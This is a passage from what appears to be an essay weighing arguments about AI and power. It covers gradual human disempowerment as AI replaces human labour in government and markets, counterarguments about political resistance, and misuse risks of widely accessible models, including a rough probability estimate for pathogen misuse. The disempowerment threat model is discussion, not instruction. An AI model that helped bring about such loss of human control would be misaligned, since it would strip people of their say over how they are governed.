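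#### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. Governments and markets now respond to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can work without human labour. This dependence on labour is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out an unjust order.

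Each replacement could seem sensible at the time. A ministry that used AI might be faster and less corrupt, and voters might welcome it. Elected politicians could then come to rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and implement them. People would still vote, but the winners would have less say over what happened. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby for more automation, as tobacco companies once used theirs to influence laws and public opinion.

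Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment would be obvious from living standards, because under relative disempowerment people could be healthier and wealthier than ever while steadily losing control.

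Carvalho explains why ordinary people might lose power even with wide access to AI. During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted welfare states and wider voting rights partly to avoid strikes and revolutions. Once machines can do the work and suppress unrest, elites have less reason to maintain these concessions. This could happen even if thousands of companies sold AI cheaply to everyone, because each company could still employ machines instead of people, and the government could still manage without those people's taxes. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, but it is the most direct challenge to the claim that wide access to AI protects ordinary people.

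#### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out the people who would resist. He objects that in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes the problem worse and nobody organises against it. In the past, people have answered disruptive technologies with political movements and new institutions. He expects much of the conflict to begin before the most powerful AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

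Voting can also protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay. Yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Carvalho himself thinks the American welfare state is unsustainable but that governments can't dismantle it. The comparison is imperfect, because pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to be old one day. But it shows that a group can have influence without economic bargaining power as long as elections are fair.

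The American midterm elections in November are some evidence that money from AI doesn't always buy influence. Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well, though AI seemed to decide few races. But the industry still needed human workers and the government still needed their taxes, so the elections can't show whether votes would count for as much once those needs disappeared. Jedlička's argument has a similar limit. People may resist, but a strike works much better before machines can do the strikers' jobs, so resistance is most likely to succeed if it comes early.

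Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse will be taking hold when other countries rely on company taxes as heavily as these two rely on oil. This test isn't sufficient, because it would wrongly count Norway as cursed. A better test would follow countries as their revenue shifted from wages to AI. If they began to spend less on schools and health, or made it harder to vote, the pessimists would have good evidence. If only countries with weak institutions did so, the best protection would be to strengthen courts and elections before the shift.

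### When wide access is dangerous

Giving everyone powerful AI also gives it to people who want to do harm. Suppose a billion people can use a model capable of guiding an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and one in 100 million of them, or ten people, would try. If each has a 1 per cent chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10 per cent. Safeguards that stop nine in ten otherwise successful attempts would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Limiting the model to a few thousand vetted scientists would reduce it much further, as long as nobody stole the model.

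Zuckerberg thinks defenders will usually win because governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals. He cites Hugging Face, which used open models to repair its systems after a recent attack. He is less confident about biology, but notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious disaster. That record is weak evidence about what would happen if a model made these compounds much easier to produce. He also suggests controlling the physical materials needed to make them, which would be useful whether or not companies restrict their models.

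His argument works better for hacking than for disease. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and people have to agree to take it. But even in software, the attacker needs only one opening. If an organisation has 1,000 systems and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being up to date, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one isn't. In August, the signatories of an open letter on cyber defence expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead, but thought it was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

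One drawback of restricting access to AI is that somebody has to decide who is trustworthy. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei has written at length about making AI safe but has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Zuckerberg's own plan would give the government unfinished models before the public gets them, so that it can secure important systems. That is sensible, but it also gives the government a head start in using the models.

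Drago and Laine propose easing the conflict by making the world harder to attack, so that companies could release more capable models at the same risk. Building these defences takes time, which is a reason to delay some releases but not to withhold them forever. Open-weight releases deserve particular care because nobody can recall the copies.

The cryptographic weaknesses will be an early test of whether such secrecy is temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer methods in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer. If the companies publish what they found once most important systems are safe, they will have delayed access only while the danger lasted. If they still say nothing years later, the public will have more reason to suspect that someone benefits from the secrecy.
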